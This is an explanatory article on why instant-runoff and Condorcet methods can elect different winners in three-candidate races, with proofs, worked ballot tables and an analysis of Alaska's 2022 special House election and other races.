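# Why Instant-Runoff and Condorcet Winners Can Differ in Three-Candidate Elections, and What Each Method Counts as Majority Support

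## How instant-runoff and Condorcet methods count three-way ballots

Instant-runoff voting and Condorcet methods both elect one person from ballots on which voters rank the candidates. Instant-runoff voting (IRV), which Americans often call ranked-choice voting, repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first preferences and moves those ballots to their next choice. When two candidates remain, the one with more ballots wins. A Condorcet method elects the candidate who would beat every rival head-to-head, if such a candidate exists. These methods are named after the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who wrote on majority decisions in the 1780s.

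With two candidates the methods cannot disagree, because both come down to asking which of the two more voters prefer. With three they can.

### The ballots

The three candidates in this example are Left, Center and Right. A voter who ranks all three can choose from six orders: Left-Center-Right, Left-Right-Center, Center-Left-Right, Center-Right-Left, Right-Center-Left and Right-Left-Center. The candidate at the top is the voter's first preference. Both methods use only the rankings, not the political positions that the names suggest.

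Many voters don't rank all three candidates. Ranking two has the same effect as ranking all three, because the remaining candidate can only be third. A voter who marks only Right, however, ranks Right above Left and Center but expresses no preference between those two. Under IRV, that ballot counts for Right while Right is in the race. If officials eliminate Right, it becomes an exhausted ballot, one that ranks none of the remaining candidates, and counts for neither Left nor Center. In a Condorcet count, the same ballot supports Right against Left and Right against Center, but counts for neither side in the comparison between Left and Center.

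### One set of ballots, two winners

Suppose 100 people vote as follows.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Right | Center | Left |
| 33 | Left | Center | Right |
| 22 | Center | Left | Right |
| 10 | Center | Right | Left |

An IRV count begins with first preferences. Right has 35, Left has 33, and Center has 32. Nobody has more than half, so officials remove Center, who is last by one vote. They then transfer Center's ballots to the voters' second choices, 22 to Left and 10 to Right. Left wins, 55 to 45.

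The other 68 voters all ranked Center second, but instant-runoff never counts those second choices because the voters' first choices reach the final round.

A Condorcet count consists of pairwise contests. Each contest uses every ballot to count how many voters rank one candidate above the other.

| Pairwise contest | Votes for the first-named | Votes for the second-named |
|---|---|---|
| Center against Right | 33 + 22 + 10 = 65 | 35 |
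| Center against Left | 35 + 22 + 10 = 67 | 33 |
| Left against Right | 33 + 22 = 55 | 35 + 10 = 45 |

Center beats Right 65 to 35 and Left 67 to 33, so Center is the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats every rival head-to-head when all ballots count. An election can't have two Condorcet winners, because each would have to beat the other.

The last row of the table repeats the final round of the IRV count, 55 to 45. An IRV count of three candidates always ends in one of the three pairwise contests, and the elimination determines which one. Here Center is eliminated, so the final round is the only pairwise contest without Center. Voting theorists call this a center squeeze, in which rivals on both sides draw first preferences away from a middle candidate, who is then eliminated early.

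A single ballot can decide which candidate is eliminated. If one of the 33 Left-Center-Right voters had put Center first and Left second, Center would have had 33 first preferences and Left 32. Officials would then have eliminated Left, all 32 of Left's ballots would have moved to Center, and Center would have beaten Right 65 to 35. In the pairwise contests, the same change would only have widened Center's lead over Left from 67–33 to 68–32.

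### Cycles

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner, because no candidate beats every other candidate head-to-head. This can happen with just three voters. If one ranks the candidates A-B-C, another B-C-A, and the third C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent.

So the instruction "elect the Condorcet winner" is incomplete, and every Condorcet method needs a further rule for cycles. There are many. Three simple ones are:

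- Minimax: elect the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is the smallest.
- Borda elimination: give two points for each first place and one for each second place (the Borda score), remove the lowest scorer, and let the remaining two face each other.
- Falling back on IRV: look for a Condorcet winner, and if there is none, run an ordinary IRV count.

All three rules elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. Minimax does so because a Condorcet winner has no defeats, and the third rule does so by definition. In Borda elimination, a candidate's Borda score on complete ballots is the number of votes that candidate receives across the two pairwise contests. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the vote in both, so the score is above average and cannot be the lowest. The Condorcet winner therefore survives the elimination and wins the remaining contest.

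In a cycle, the rules can elect different candidates. Suppose 31 voters rank the candidates A-B-C, 40 rank them B-C-A and 29 rank them C-A-B. A beats B 60 to 40, B beats C 71 to 29, and C beats A 69 to 31. Minimax elects B, whose only loss is by 20 votes, while A loses by 38 and C by 42. The Borda scores are 111 for B, 98 for C and 91 for A, so Borda elimination removes A, and B then beats C. The IRV fallback instead removes C, who has the fewest first preferences, and A then beats B.

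No voting rule avoids the underlying problem. If B wins, 60 voters would have preferred A, and if A wins, 69 would have preferred C.

### What counts as a majority

In a two-candidate election, a candidate has a majority if more than half of the voters who have a preference prefer that candidate. With three candidates, "majority" has no agreed meaning. It might mean more than half of all first preferences, which nobody has in the example of Left, Center and Right. It might also mean more than half of the remaining ballots in the last round of an IRV count, which Left has, or more than half in each pairwise contest, which Center has. Supporters of Left and supporters of Center can therefore both correctly claim a majority.

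Condorcet methods and instant-runoff differ in which voters they count when comparing two candidates while a third is still in the race. Condorcet methods count everyone who ranks one candidate above the other, which is broad support. Instant-runoff counts only those who rank that candidate above all the other major contenders, which is core support.

An instant-runoff winner can have a majority in the final round without having a majority of all the ballots cast, because ballots that rank none of the remaining candidates are exhausted and drop out of the count. In Alaska's 2026 election for the US House of Representatives, the Republican incumbent Nick Begich finished with 140,412 votes to 133,044 for the independent Bill Hill, or 51.3 percent of the ballots still in the count. But 287,495 ballots had counted for one of the four listed candidates in the first round, and Begich's final total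 is 48.8 percent of those. Between the first and final rounds, 14,039 ballots were exhausted. Oberstaedt and Buskey (2026), who work for FairVote, an American group that campaigns for ranked-choice voting, write in *Alaska approves ranked choice voting for third time in a row* that the system has "ensured majority winners" in the state. The claim holds if it means a majority of the ballots that still rank a finalist, but not if it means a majority of all the ballots cast in this race.

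Condorcet counts raise the same question. Voters who rank neither candidate in a pair, such as those who rank only the third candidate, take no part in that contest, so a candidate can win it with fewer than half of all the ballots.

### Where governments use the two methods

Australia elects its House of Representatives by IRV, and Ireland its president. Oberstaedt and Buskey count 51 U.S. cities, counties and states with ranked-choice voting, up from 10 cities in 2016. In the United States, that term also covers a proportional method that uses the same kind of ballot to fill several seats at once. *Where will ranked choice voting be used in the 2026 elections?* (Oberstaedt and Huang, 2026) lists places due to use ranked ballots that November, and marks the city councils of Portland, Oregon, and Albany, California, as proportional, along with a board in Arden, Delaware. The number of places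 that use IRV itself is therefore probably somewhat below 51.

Alaska has the widest statewide use of IRV, electing its governor, legislature and members of Congress this way after an open primary that sends four candidates to the general election. Maine uses the method for Congress. Mantell (2026), in *FairVote news update*, counts 14 cities and counties that held ranked-choice elections in November 2026, including San Francisco, Oakland and Washington, DC, which had first used the method in its June primaries.

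One of the new users, Multnomah County in Oregon, had a race for commission chair with three listed candidates. The early count that Sumpter (2026), in *A big night for ranked choice voting*, reproduces gives these figures:

| Candidate | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon Singleton | 101,878 | 115,854 |
| Julia Brim-Edwards | 69,424 | 90,130 |
| Sharon Meieran | 44,860 | removed |
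| Write-ins | 591 | removed |

Of the 45,451 ballots to be transferred, 20,706 went to Brim-Edwards, 13,976 went to Singleton, and 10,769 were exhausted, meaning they could not count for either candidate. Brim-Edwards gained more votes than Singleton but had started too far behind to win. The second round is also the pairwise contest between the two, so Singleton won that as well.

Even so, the table does not prove that Singleton was the Condorcet winner. It contains no contest between her and Meieran, because the rounds don't show whom Brim-Edwards's supporters ranked second. For Meieran to have beaten Singleton, more than four in five of those supporters would have had to rank Meieran higher. That is unlikely, but only the full ballots could rule it out. Some election offices, including Alaska's, publish a cast vote record, a file of the rankings on each ballot. Sumpter reports that FairVote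 had used Alaska's file to run its own preliminary IRV tallies by the day after the election. Anyone can use the same kind of file to work out the pairwise contests.

IRV and Condorcet methods had to elect the same candidates in Alaska's other two statewide races in 2026. Mary Peltola received 50.14 percent in the certified Senate results, according to the Alaska Beacon's *Alaska Division of Elections certifies 2026 election results* (2026). Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins also won the governorship with more than half of the first preferences. A candidate whom more than half the voters rank first beats every rival head-to-head and is therefore also the Condorcet winner. The two methods can elect different people only when no candidate gets more than half of the first preferences.

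On the same day, Alaskans voted to keep the system, which they had first approved in 2020. Percival (2026) reported in *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election* that an unofficial count on November 13 had 53.52 percent against repeal and 46.48 percent for it, a lead of 18,655 votes. The state certified its election results ten days later. An earlier repeal attempt, in 2024, failed by only 743 votes out of more than 320,000, according to the Alaska Lieutenant Governor's Office's *Lieutenant Governor Nancy Dahlstrom announces completion of Ballot Measure 2 recount* (2024). The larger margin in 2026 is not clear evidence of support for IRV, because the measure would also have brought back party primaries and removed campaign-finance disclosure rules. A voter could have opposed it without much liking the ranked ballot. Voters were choosing between the existing package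 and general elections in which each voter marks a single name, with no option for a Condorcet method.

Elsewhere the results were mixed. Longmont, Colorado, and Irvine, California, voted to adopt ranked-choice voting, which Irvine will use for mayor and city council from 2028. The margin in Irvine was small. *Irvine Voters Approve Ranked Choice Voting, With 52% in Favor*, from the campaign group Voter Choice Irvine, gives an early count of 33,138 votes in favor. Honolulu rejected its measure, as Winger (2026) noted the next day in *Ranked Choice Voting Leads in Longmont, Colorado and Irvine, California*. Later in November, the council of Rockville, Maryland, voted unanimously for a city code change that Mantell says puts the city on track to use the method from 2031. By FairVote's tally, supporters have won 36 of the last 38 city ballot measures. They have done much worse in statewide votes,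 which that tally excludes. In 2024, Colorado, Idaho, Nevada and Oregon all rejected ranked-choice measures.

No government appears to elect its officials by a Condorcet method today. Marquette, Michigan, did so in the 1920s, using a relative of the Borda elimination rule. Some private organizations do so now, including the volunteer software project Debian, which elects its leader this way. Evidence on what a Condorcet count would do in public elections therefore comes mostly from recounting ballots that people marked under IRV. Those voters and the candidates might have behaved differently under a Condorcet method.

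## When the two winners differ: the Condorcet winner has the fewest first preferences

In the example of Left, Center and Right, IRV eliminated Center, the Condorcet winner, because Center had the fewest first preferences. McCune and Wilson (2026) state in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?* that when a three-candidate election has a Condorcet winner, IRV and Condorcet methods choose different winners if and only if that candidate has the fewest first preferences.

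### The proof

Assume for now that every voter ranks all three candidates and that no count ends in a tie.

A candidate with more than half of the first preferences wins under both methods, as in Alaska's 2026 races for senator and governor. The two winners can therefore differ only when nobody has a majority of first preferences.

In a three-candidate election, IRV eliminates the candidate with the fewest first preferences, and the final round is the pairwise contest between the other two. A Condorcet winner who reaches that round wins, so they can lose only by having the fewest first preferences.

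The smallest of three unequal shares is below one third, so a Condorcet winner with at least a third of the first preferences isn't eliminated in the first round. A Condorcet winner with less than a third can also avoid elimination, for example with 30 percent when another candidate has 25 percent.

When the methods disagree, the IRV winner beats the other finalist in the last round but would lose head-to-head to the Condorcet winner. The pairwise order is therefore Condorcet winner first, IRV winner second, and the other finalist third. *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (Hyman, Otis and colleagues, 2023), a defense of IRV, states the same result. The order of first preferences can be the exact reverse. In the opening example, it is Right, Left, Center, while the pairwise order is Center, Left, Right.

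IRV never elects a candidate who would lose to both of the others, whereas plurality voting easily can. Whenever IRV and a Condorcet method disagree, the Condorcet method elects the candidate with the fewest first preferences, and McCune and Wilson doubt that voters would often accept that result.

None of this applies when there is no Condorcet winner. The IRV winner can lose head-to-head to the eliminated candidate even if that candidate is not a Condorcet winner. McCune and Wilson give the 2021 Minneapolis city council race in Ward 2 as a real case. With three candidates left, Yusra Arab had 3,236 votes, Robin Worlobah 2,879 and Cam Gordon 2,800. Gordon was eliminated, and Worlobah then beat Arab by 4,056 to 4,037. Gordon would have beaten Worlobah head-to-head but lost to Arab, so the three formed a cycle.

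### How many second choices it takes

A candidate with fewer first preferences than either rival needs many second choices to beat them both, and simple algebra gives the minimum number.

Call the Condorcet winner C and the rivals A and B, and let c be C's share of first preferences. Let x be the share of all voters who rank A first and C second, and y the share who rank B first and C second. Against A, C has the votes of C's own supporters and of the B supporters who put C second. C therefore beats A if c + y is more than one half, and beats B if c + x is more than one half. Adding the two conditions gives

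x + y > 1 − 2c.

Supporters of A and B together make up 1 − c of the electorate, so more than (1 − 2c)/(1 − c) of them must rank C second.

| C's first preferences | Share of rivals' supporters who must rank C second, taken together | Second choices C needs from each rival's supporters, per 100 voters in all |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | more than 53% | more than 18 |
| 30% | more than 57% | more than 20 |
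| 25% | more than 67% | more than 25 |
| 20% | more than 75% | more than 30 |
| 10% | more than 89% | more than 40 |

If C has just under one third of first preferences, C must be the second choice of a little over half the rivals' supporters to be the Condorcet winner. That share rises as C's first preferences fall. With no first preferences, C would need more than 100 percent, so a Condorcet winner in a three-candidate election must be at least one voter's first choice.

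The condition in the middle column is necessary but not sufficient, because C needs enough second choices from both A's and B's supporters. Suppose A has 36 first preferences, B has 34 and C has 30. If all 36 of A's supporters but only 14 of B's rank C second, C gets 50 of the 70 second choices, or 71 percent, well above the 57 percent in the table. C then beats B by 66 to 34 but loses to A by 44 to 56. The last column gives the full test, which C passes here only with more than 20 second choices from each group.

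C is the Condorcet winner because of the second choices of the other two candidates' supporters, which the IRV count never reaches. The second choices of C's own supporters don't affect whether C beats either rival, but they settle which rival IRV elects once C is out.

### Ballots that stop early

In American three-candidate instant-runoff races where no candidate is far ahead, the median share of voters who rank only one candidate is about 35 percent, according to McCune and Wilson.

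The main result survives, because such ballots count the same way in the final round as in the matching pairwise contest. A Condorcet winner who reaches the last two still wins. What changes is the second-choice requirement. A supporter of B who stops after one name no longer helps C against A, but doesn't help A either. Let z be the share of all voters who put A and B in the top two places, in either order. The same addition as before now gives

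x + y − z > 1 − 3c.

C needs a lead in second choices, not a fixed number of them. With 30 percent of first preferences, C's lead must be more than 10 percent of all voters. C can therefore win with fewer second choices than the minimum in the table if many voters leave their second choice blank, provided that few of the others rank C last. But blank second choices usually hurt a candidate who depends on second choices more than they help.

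An example with 480 voters in *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows how little it can take for the two winners to differ.

| First preference | A second | B second | C second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 20 | 130 | 30 | 180 |
| B | 40 | – | 120 | 10 | 170 |
| C | 50 | 70 | – | 10 | 130 |

IRV removes C, and B beats A by 240 to 230. C is the Condorcet winner, with 250 to 220 against A and 260 to 190 against B. (The paper prints 230 for the last figure, but the ballots add up to 190.)

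Suppose that 31 of the 120 voters who ranked B first and C second had marked only B. C would lose to A by 219 to 220, and the result would be a cycle. If instead 71 of the 130 voters who ranked A first and C second had marked only A, C would lose to B by 189 to 190. B would then be both the IRV winner and the Condorcet winner because voters who liked B least had left C off their ballots. B wins the IRV count 240 to 230 in all three versions.

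McCune and colleagues estimate that the two methods would also have agreed in Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House if about 8,500 more ballots had been marked only for Sarah Palin. Mary Peltola, the IRV winner, would then have been the Condorcet winner too. Agreement on the ballots as marked is therefore weak evidence that the methods would agree if the ballots showed what voters think of all three candidates.

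### Why a middle candidate runs short of first preferences

The usual explanation for why a candidate gets many second choices but few first ones places the candidates on a line. Preferences are single-peaked if all voters agree on the candidates' order along the line, and each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favorite in either direction. The line usually runs from left to right, but Grofman and Feld (2004) point out in *If you like the alternative vote (a.k.a. the instant runoff)* that in a society split between two ethnic groups, it may run from one group's hard-liners to the other's, with the conciliators in between.

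With Left, Center and Right on the line, single-peaked preferences rule out two of the six possible orders, Left-Right-Center and Right-Left-Center, so no voter ranks Center last. Only Left's supporters prefer Left to Center, and only Right's supporters prefer Right to Center. Center is therefore the Condorcet winner unless Left or Right has an outright majority of first preferences. Because all of Left's and Right's supporters rank Center second, Center meets the requirement in the table even with 10 percent of first preferences. On a line with complete ballots, instant-runoff and Condorcet methods disagree exactly when no candidate has a majority of first preferences and the middle candidate has the fewest.

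This is a special case of the median voter theorem, which the Scottish economist Duncan Black published in 1948. If an odd number of voters are lined up from left to right, the middle voter's favorite is the Condorcet winner, however many candidates there are. *Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences* (2026) explains that, against any candidate to the left, the median voter's favorite wins the whole right half of the electorate and some voters between the two candidates. The reverse holds against any candidate to the right.

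With three candidates, the median voter's whole ranking matches the pairwise order, so when a squeeze happens on a line, IRV elects the median voter's second choice. The opening example, from the Center for Election Science, an American group that promotes approval voting, fits this pattern. When its 100 voters are lined up from left to right, the two in the middle rank Center first, Left second and Right third, and IRV elects Left.

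The median voter's favorite can have few first preferences, because a middle candidate gets them only from voters between the two rivals. That share shrinks as the rivals move closer to the middle. Suppose voters are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and Center stands at 50. With rivals at 10 and 90, Center is the nearest candidate for everyone from 30 to 70, which is 40 percent of the electorate and enough to lead. With rivals at 20 and 80, Center is nearest only for voters from 35 to 65, and is eliminated with 30 percent against 35 for each rival.

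With voters spread evenly, Center's share of first preferences is always half the distance between the two rivals, wherever Center stands between them. Center can still avoid elimination by moving toward one rival and taking some of that rival's votes. If Center moves from 50 to 35, it still has 30 percent, but Left drops to 27.5 percent and is eliminated, and Center then beats Right.

The distribution of voters can also squeeze a middle candidate, even when both rivals are far away. If 42 percent of voters cluster at one end of the line, 42 percent at the other and 16 percent in the middle, the middle candidate may get only 16 percent of first preferences but would beat either rival by 58 to 42.

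This depends on voters at each end preferring the middle option to the far end, and sometimes they don't. Grofman and Feld give the example of American hawks late in the Vietnam War, some of whom ranked all-out war first, withdrawal second and the half-hearted policy in between last. If every voter ranked the middle option last, it would have no first preferences, so one of the other two would have a majority and the methods would agree. Grofman and Feld think such preferences are much rarer than single-peaked ones. That seems right for most elections, though it is easy to imagine a middle candidate whom both sides distrust.

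### The same pattern without a line

The proof requires only that one candidate have the fewest first preferences and enough second choices from supporters of both other candidates, whether or not the candidates can be placed on a line. Voters may rank that candidate second for any reason, such as experience, a shared hometown, or having heard nothing bad about them.

The 480 ballots in the earlier table can't be explained by placing the candidates on a line. On a line with three candidates, the middle one is nobody's last choice. Here, among the voters who gave a second choice, 190 put A last, 180 put B last and 60 put C last. C is still the Condorcet winner and has the fewest first preferences. Similarly, 8,297 voters in Alaska in 2022 ranked Nick Begich, the supposed middle candidate, below both rivals.

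McCune and Wilson also find squeezes in two dimensions, for instance with economic views on one axis and social views on the other. In their simulated electorates, each voter ranks the candidates by distance, and the candidate closest to the center of the whole electorate can be eliminated first. On a line, every voter who ranks another candidate first ranks the middle candidate, C, second. That isn't guaranteed in two dimensions, where there may also be no Condorcet winner.

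### Four or more candidates

With more than three candidates, a Condorcet winner still loses under instant-runoff only if eliminated before the final round. But there are now several rounds in which that can happen, and after the first, the totals include transferred votes. A candidate who starts with many first preferences can therefore be overtaken by others who receive more transfers.

Grofman and Feld construct an example with five candidates and voters spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 100. A stands at 9, B at 29, C at 50, D at 71 and E at 91. C is the Condorcet winner and also leads the first count with 21 percent, while B and D have 20.5 percent each and A and E have 19 percent each. IRV removes A and E, and their votes all go to their neighbors B and D, who then have 39.5 percent each. C still has 21 percent and is eliminated next.

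They also prove that this can't happen to the first-preference leader when there are four or fewer candidates on a line, because only one rival can gain enough from transfers to overtake the leader. If preferences don't fit a line, it can happen with four candidates. Suppose 28 voters rank C first and the other 72 vote as follows.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 26 | A-C-B-D |
| 25 | B-C-A-D |
| 10 | D-A-C-B |
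| 11 | D-B-C-A |

C leads on first preferences, and D is eliminated with 21. D's votes lift A and B to 36 each, so C is now last and is eliminated next. C would have beaten each of A and B head to head by 64 to 36, and D by 79 to 21. Andy Montroll, the Condorcet winner in the 2009 mayoral race in Burlington, Vermont, was also eliminated when three candidates remained, after others with fewer first preferences.

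A slightly wider form of the one-third rule still holds. Morton (2025), in *The Australian Vote*, a defense of Australia's use of IRV, proves that a Condorcet winner with more than a third of the votes at any stage is certain to win, however many candidates there are. While three or more remain, a candidate with more than a third can't be last, since every other candidate would also need more than a third. If the only ballots exhausted are those of candidates already eliminated, a candidate's total never falls during the count, so the Condorcet winner reaches the final pair and wins.

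At the other extreme, a Condorcet winner can have no first preferences. In an example from Morton, 40 percent of voters rank the candidates A-C-B-D, 35 percent B-C-D-A and 25 percent D-C-B-A. Every voter ranks C second. C beats A with 60 percent, B with 65 percent and D with 75 percent, but IRV eliminates C first and elects B.

The IRV winner can also rank below second in the pairwise order. If 40 voters rank the candidates A-C-D-B, 35 B-C-D-A, 13 C-D-A-B and 12 D-C-A-B, IRV eliminates D and then C, and A beats B. But A would lose head-to-head to both C and D, 60 to 40. The IRV winner always beats the other finalist, but with four candidates, that finalist may be the only candidate the winner can beat.

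## Core support and broad support, worked through in Alaska and Burlington

Hyman and colleagues make IRV and Condorcet counts easier to compare by describing both as sets of pairwise contests, whereas people usually describe IRV as a series of eliminations. In their account, each method compares each pair of candidates and ranks the one with more votes higher, but IRV leaves out the ballots of voters who prefer another major candidate to both. They also give exact definitions of "core support" and "broad support", terms that come from the writer Steven Hill.

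### Major and minor candidates

The definitions depend on the order in which a method places the candidates. IRV places them in reverse order of elimination, with the winner first, the losing finalist second, and the first candidate eliminated last.

A candidate is minor relative to Y if they finish below Y, and major relative to Y otherwise, so Y is major relative to itself. In the opening example, IRV's order is Left, Right, Center. Center is therefore minor relative to Right, and no candidate is minor relative to Center because Center finishes last.

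"Major" and "minor" refer only to candidates' places in the order, not to a difference in size. Center is minor relative to Right, despite having 32 first preferences to Right's 35. Every other candidate is major relative to the one in last place, even a candidate with 1 percent of the vote.

A core contest between X and a lower-placed Y compares the core support of each. X's core support is the voters who rank X above every other candidate who is major relative to Y, and Y's is the voters who rank Y above all the other candidates in that major group. A voter can rank any number of minor candidates above X and still count for X, but a voter who ranks a third major candidate above both X and Y counts for neither.

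X's broad support against Y consists of all voters who rank X above Y, whoever their favorite is. It doesn't depend on where any candidate finishes.

With three candidates, the core contest between the top two uses all ballots, because the only other candidate is minor. The two core contests against the last-placed candidate use only first preferences. Core and broad support can therefore give different results only in the two pairs that include the last-placed candidate, whom IRV eliminates first.

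A method meets the core support criterion if, for every two candidates, the one it places higher has more core support. Because core support itself depends on the order, one tests a proposed order by working out which candidates are major under it and then checking each contest. The Condorcet order from the opening example is Center, Left, Right. Right is last, so everyone is major and only first preferences count in contests with Right. Right has 35 of these, more than Left or Center, so the order fails. The order Left, Right, Center passes because Center has fewer first preferences than either rival, and Left beats Right by 55 to 45 once Center is minor.

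### Why only IRV meets the core support criterion

Hyman and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the order that passes is always the IRV order. Their proof works upward from last place.

Suppose an order meets the criterion, and let Y be the candidate in last place. No candidate is minor relative to Y, so each candidate's core support against Y is that candidate's first preferences. The criterion requires every candidate above Y to have more first preferences than Y. Y therefore has the fewest, and IRV eliminates Y first.

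Let Z be the candidate just above Y. Only Y is minor relative to Z, so a candidate's core support against Z is the number of voters who rank that candidate highest when Y is ignored. This equals the candidate's total in the second round of an IRV count, after Y's ballots have moved to their next choices. Every candidate above Z must have a larger total than Z, so IRV eliminates Z second. The same argument applies to each higher place, up to the contest between the top two, where all ballots count, so the whole order matches IRV's.

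The converse also holds. The candidate eliminated in each IRV round has fewer votes than every candidate who remains, as the criterion requires. Ballots that rank only some candidates don't affect the argument, because a ballot that ranks none of the major candidates counts as support for nobody under either description.

This proof rests on a criterion that restates the IRV count in terms of pairs, not on weaker principles that a critic might already accept. Anyone who objects to the count can therefore object to the criterion for the same reason. The restatement is still useful because it shows that a defender of IRV has to justify leaving some voters out of some contests. To justify this, Hyman and colleagues, two of whom work for FairVote, appeal to freedom of association and compare the exclusion to a party primary.

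The matching criterion for broad support is that any two candidates must be ranked in the order favored by the majority of all ballots that state a preference between them. This is easier to check than the core support criterion, but no order can meet it when the majorities form a cycle, as they did in the 2021 Minneapolis council race. The core support criterion still gives an order in that race, with Worlobah first, Arab second and Gordon third.

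Core support always orders the candidates, apart from ties, but which ballots count in a contest between two of them depends on where the third finishes. This dependence is also why IRV violates monotonicity, the requirement that ranking a winner higher on some ballots never make that candidate lose.

### Alaska, August 2022

Don Young, Alaska's only member of the US House, died in March 2022. The special election to replace him, on August 16, was Alaska's first statewide election to use IRV. Four candidates had advanced from the primary, but the independent Al Gross withdrew. That left Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. According to Ballotpedia's *United States House of Representatives special election in Alaska, 2022*, the state Republican Party endorsed Begich and Donald Trump endorsed Palin.

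The count began by eliminating the write-in candidates. RCVis' *Alaska House of Representatives Special Election*, a round-by-round display of the official results, shows that 2,974 ballots ranked a write-in first. Of these, 2,890 moved to one of the three named candidates and 84 dropped out, leaving 188,582 ballots in the count. In this section, "first preference" means the highest-ranked of the three named candidates.

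| First preference | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |

The official round totals include the second choices of Begich's voters but not those of Peltola's or Palin's. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022) gets the rest from the state's cast vote record. *Ranked Choice Voting and Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (Clelland, 2023) independently found identical totals from the same record. Graham-Squire and McCune warn that the six figures for Peltola's and Palin's voters could be off by tiny amounts, because the state's rules leave some doubt about how to read a few ballots. That hardly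 matters here, since the closest contest that depends on those figures has a margin of 8,408 votes.

IRV ranks Peltola first, Palin second and Begich third. Because Begich places below Palin, the contest between Peltola and Palin includes all ballots, even those that rank Begich first. Peltola gets 91,266 votes, with 75,799 from her own voters and 15,467 from Begich's. Palin gets 86,026, with 58,973 from her own voters and 27,053 from Begich's. The other 11,290 Begich voters marked only him, so they express no preference between Peltola and Palin. A Condorcet count of this pair gives the same result.

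IRV and Condorcet methods use different sets of ballots to compare Begich with Peltola. Palin has more first-choice votes than Begich, so IRV leaves out the 58,973 ballots that rank her first. On the other 129,609, Peltola leads Begich by 75,799 to 53,810. A Condorcet count includes Palin's voters. Of these, 21,272 marked nobody else and don't affect the comparison. The other 37,701 favor Begich by 34,049 to 3,652, which turns his deficit of 21,989 votes into a lead of 8,408, with 87,859 votes to Peltola's 79,451.

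IRV leaves Peltola's voters out of the comparison between Begich and Palin, which Palin leads by 58,973 to 53,810. Of the 52,052 Peltola voters who marked a second choice, 47,407 (91 percent) chose Begich. With their ballots included, Begich wins by 101,217 to 63,618.

| Contest | Core ballots only | All ballots | No preference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola against Palin | 91,266 to 86,026 | 91,266 to 86,026 | 11,290 |
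| Peltola against Begich | 75,799 to 53,810 | 79,451 to 87,859 | 21,272 |
| Palin against Begich | 58,973 to 53,810 | 63,618 to 101,217 | 23,747 |

Begich loses both of his core contests and wins both of his broad ones. The Condorcet order is Begich, Peltola, Palin.

In all, 89,753 voters, or 47.6 percent, marked a second choice that the IRV count never used. In the final round, their ballots counted only for their favorite.

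Palin counted as a major candidate relative to Begich only because she led him by 5,163 first preferences. If 2,582 of the voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second had swapped the two, Begich would have had 56,392 first preferences to Palin's 56,391. Palin would have finished last and become minor relative to Begich, so IRV would have counted her voters' preferences between Begich and Peltola. Begich would then have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451, even though no voter had changed which of those two they preferred.

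Defenders of IRV also use the word "broad" in a looser sense. In *From Peltola to Begich, Ranked Choice Voting Delivered What Alaskans Wanted*, Vanderklipp (2026) argues that the method favors candidates with broad popular support and cites Peltola's appeal to Begich's voters. Among those voters, 29 percent did rank her second, enough to put her ahead of Palin. But Begich had broader support than Peltola when the two were compared directly.

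### What each majority is a majority of

Bristow-Johnson (2023), in *The failure of Instant Runoff to accomplish the purpose*, uses "simple majority" to mean more than half of the voters who choose between two candidates, and "absolute majority" to mean more than half of all ballots.

In Alaska, an absolute majority of the 188,582 ballots would have been 94,292.

| Lead | Votes | Share of votes in that contest | Share of all ballots |
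|---|---|---|---|
| Begich over Palin, all ballots | 101,217 | 61.4% | 53.7% |
| Begich over Peltola, all ballots | 87,859 | 52.5% | 46.6% |
| Peltola over Palin, all ballots | 91,266 | 51.5% | 48.4% |
| Peltola over Begich, core ballots | 75,799 | 58.5% | 40.2% |
| Palin over Begich, core ballots | 58,973 | 52.3% | 31.3% |

Only Begich's total against Palin was an absolute majority. Peltola's winning total was 3,026 votes short of one, and Begich's total against Peltola was 6,433 short. So neither side can claim that more than half of all these voters preferred its candidate to each of the others. Clelland points out that no voting method can guarantee the winner a majority of all votes cast when there are more than two candidates.

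Peltola's 48.4 percent was her share against Palin, while Begich's 46.6 percent was his share against Peltola, so the two figures are not directly comparable. In the contest between Peltola and Begich, she received 42.1 percent of all ballots.

A candidate's share of all ballots in a pairwise contest also depends on how many voters expressed no preference between the two candidates. In this election, 56,309 voters, or 30 percent, marked only one of the three candidates, so their ballots expressed no preference between the other two. Of these ballots, only the 11,290 marked for Begich alone were exhausted, because Palin and Peltola both reached the final round. Begich was preferred to Peltola on a smaller share of all ballots than Peltola was to Palin, despite his larger margin, because nearly twice as many voters expressed no preference between Begich and Peltola as between Peltola and Palin.

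The Alaska Division of Elections' *2022 Special General Election for U.S. Representative* (2022) uses a slightly wider definition of an exhausted ballot, which also covers ballots that give two candidates the same rank or skip at least two ranks in a row at the point where the next choice would count. Ballotpedia lists 11,243 of the 11,290 Begich ballots that did not transfer to another candidate as exhausted, and the other 47 as giving more than one candidate the same rank.

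Alaska's election law, in the text FindLaw reproduces, requires more than half of the active ballots for a win in the first round. When two candidates remain, the winner needs only the greatest number of votes, which need not be an absolute majority.

Even "all ballots" can have more than one meaning. The figure of 188,582 excludes the 84 ballots that dropped out with the write-in candidates. In the critical analysis *When Things Get Worse*, litarvan identifies another 3,177 ballots that counted for nobody and blames voter confusion. Some of those voters may have skipped the race, since the state defines blank ballots to include those with no rankings.

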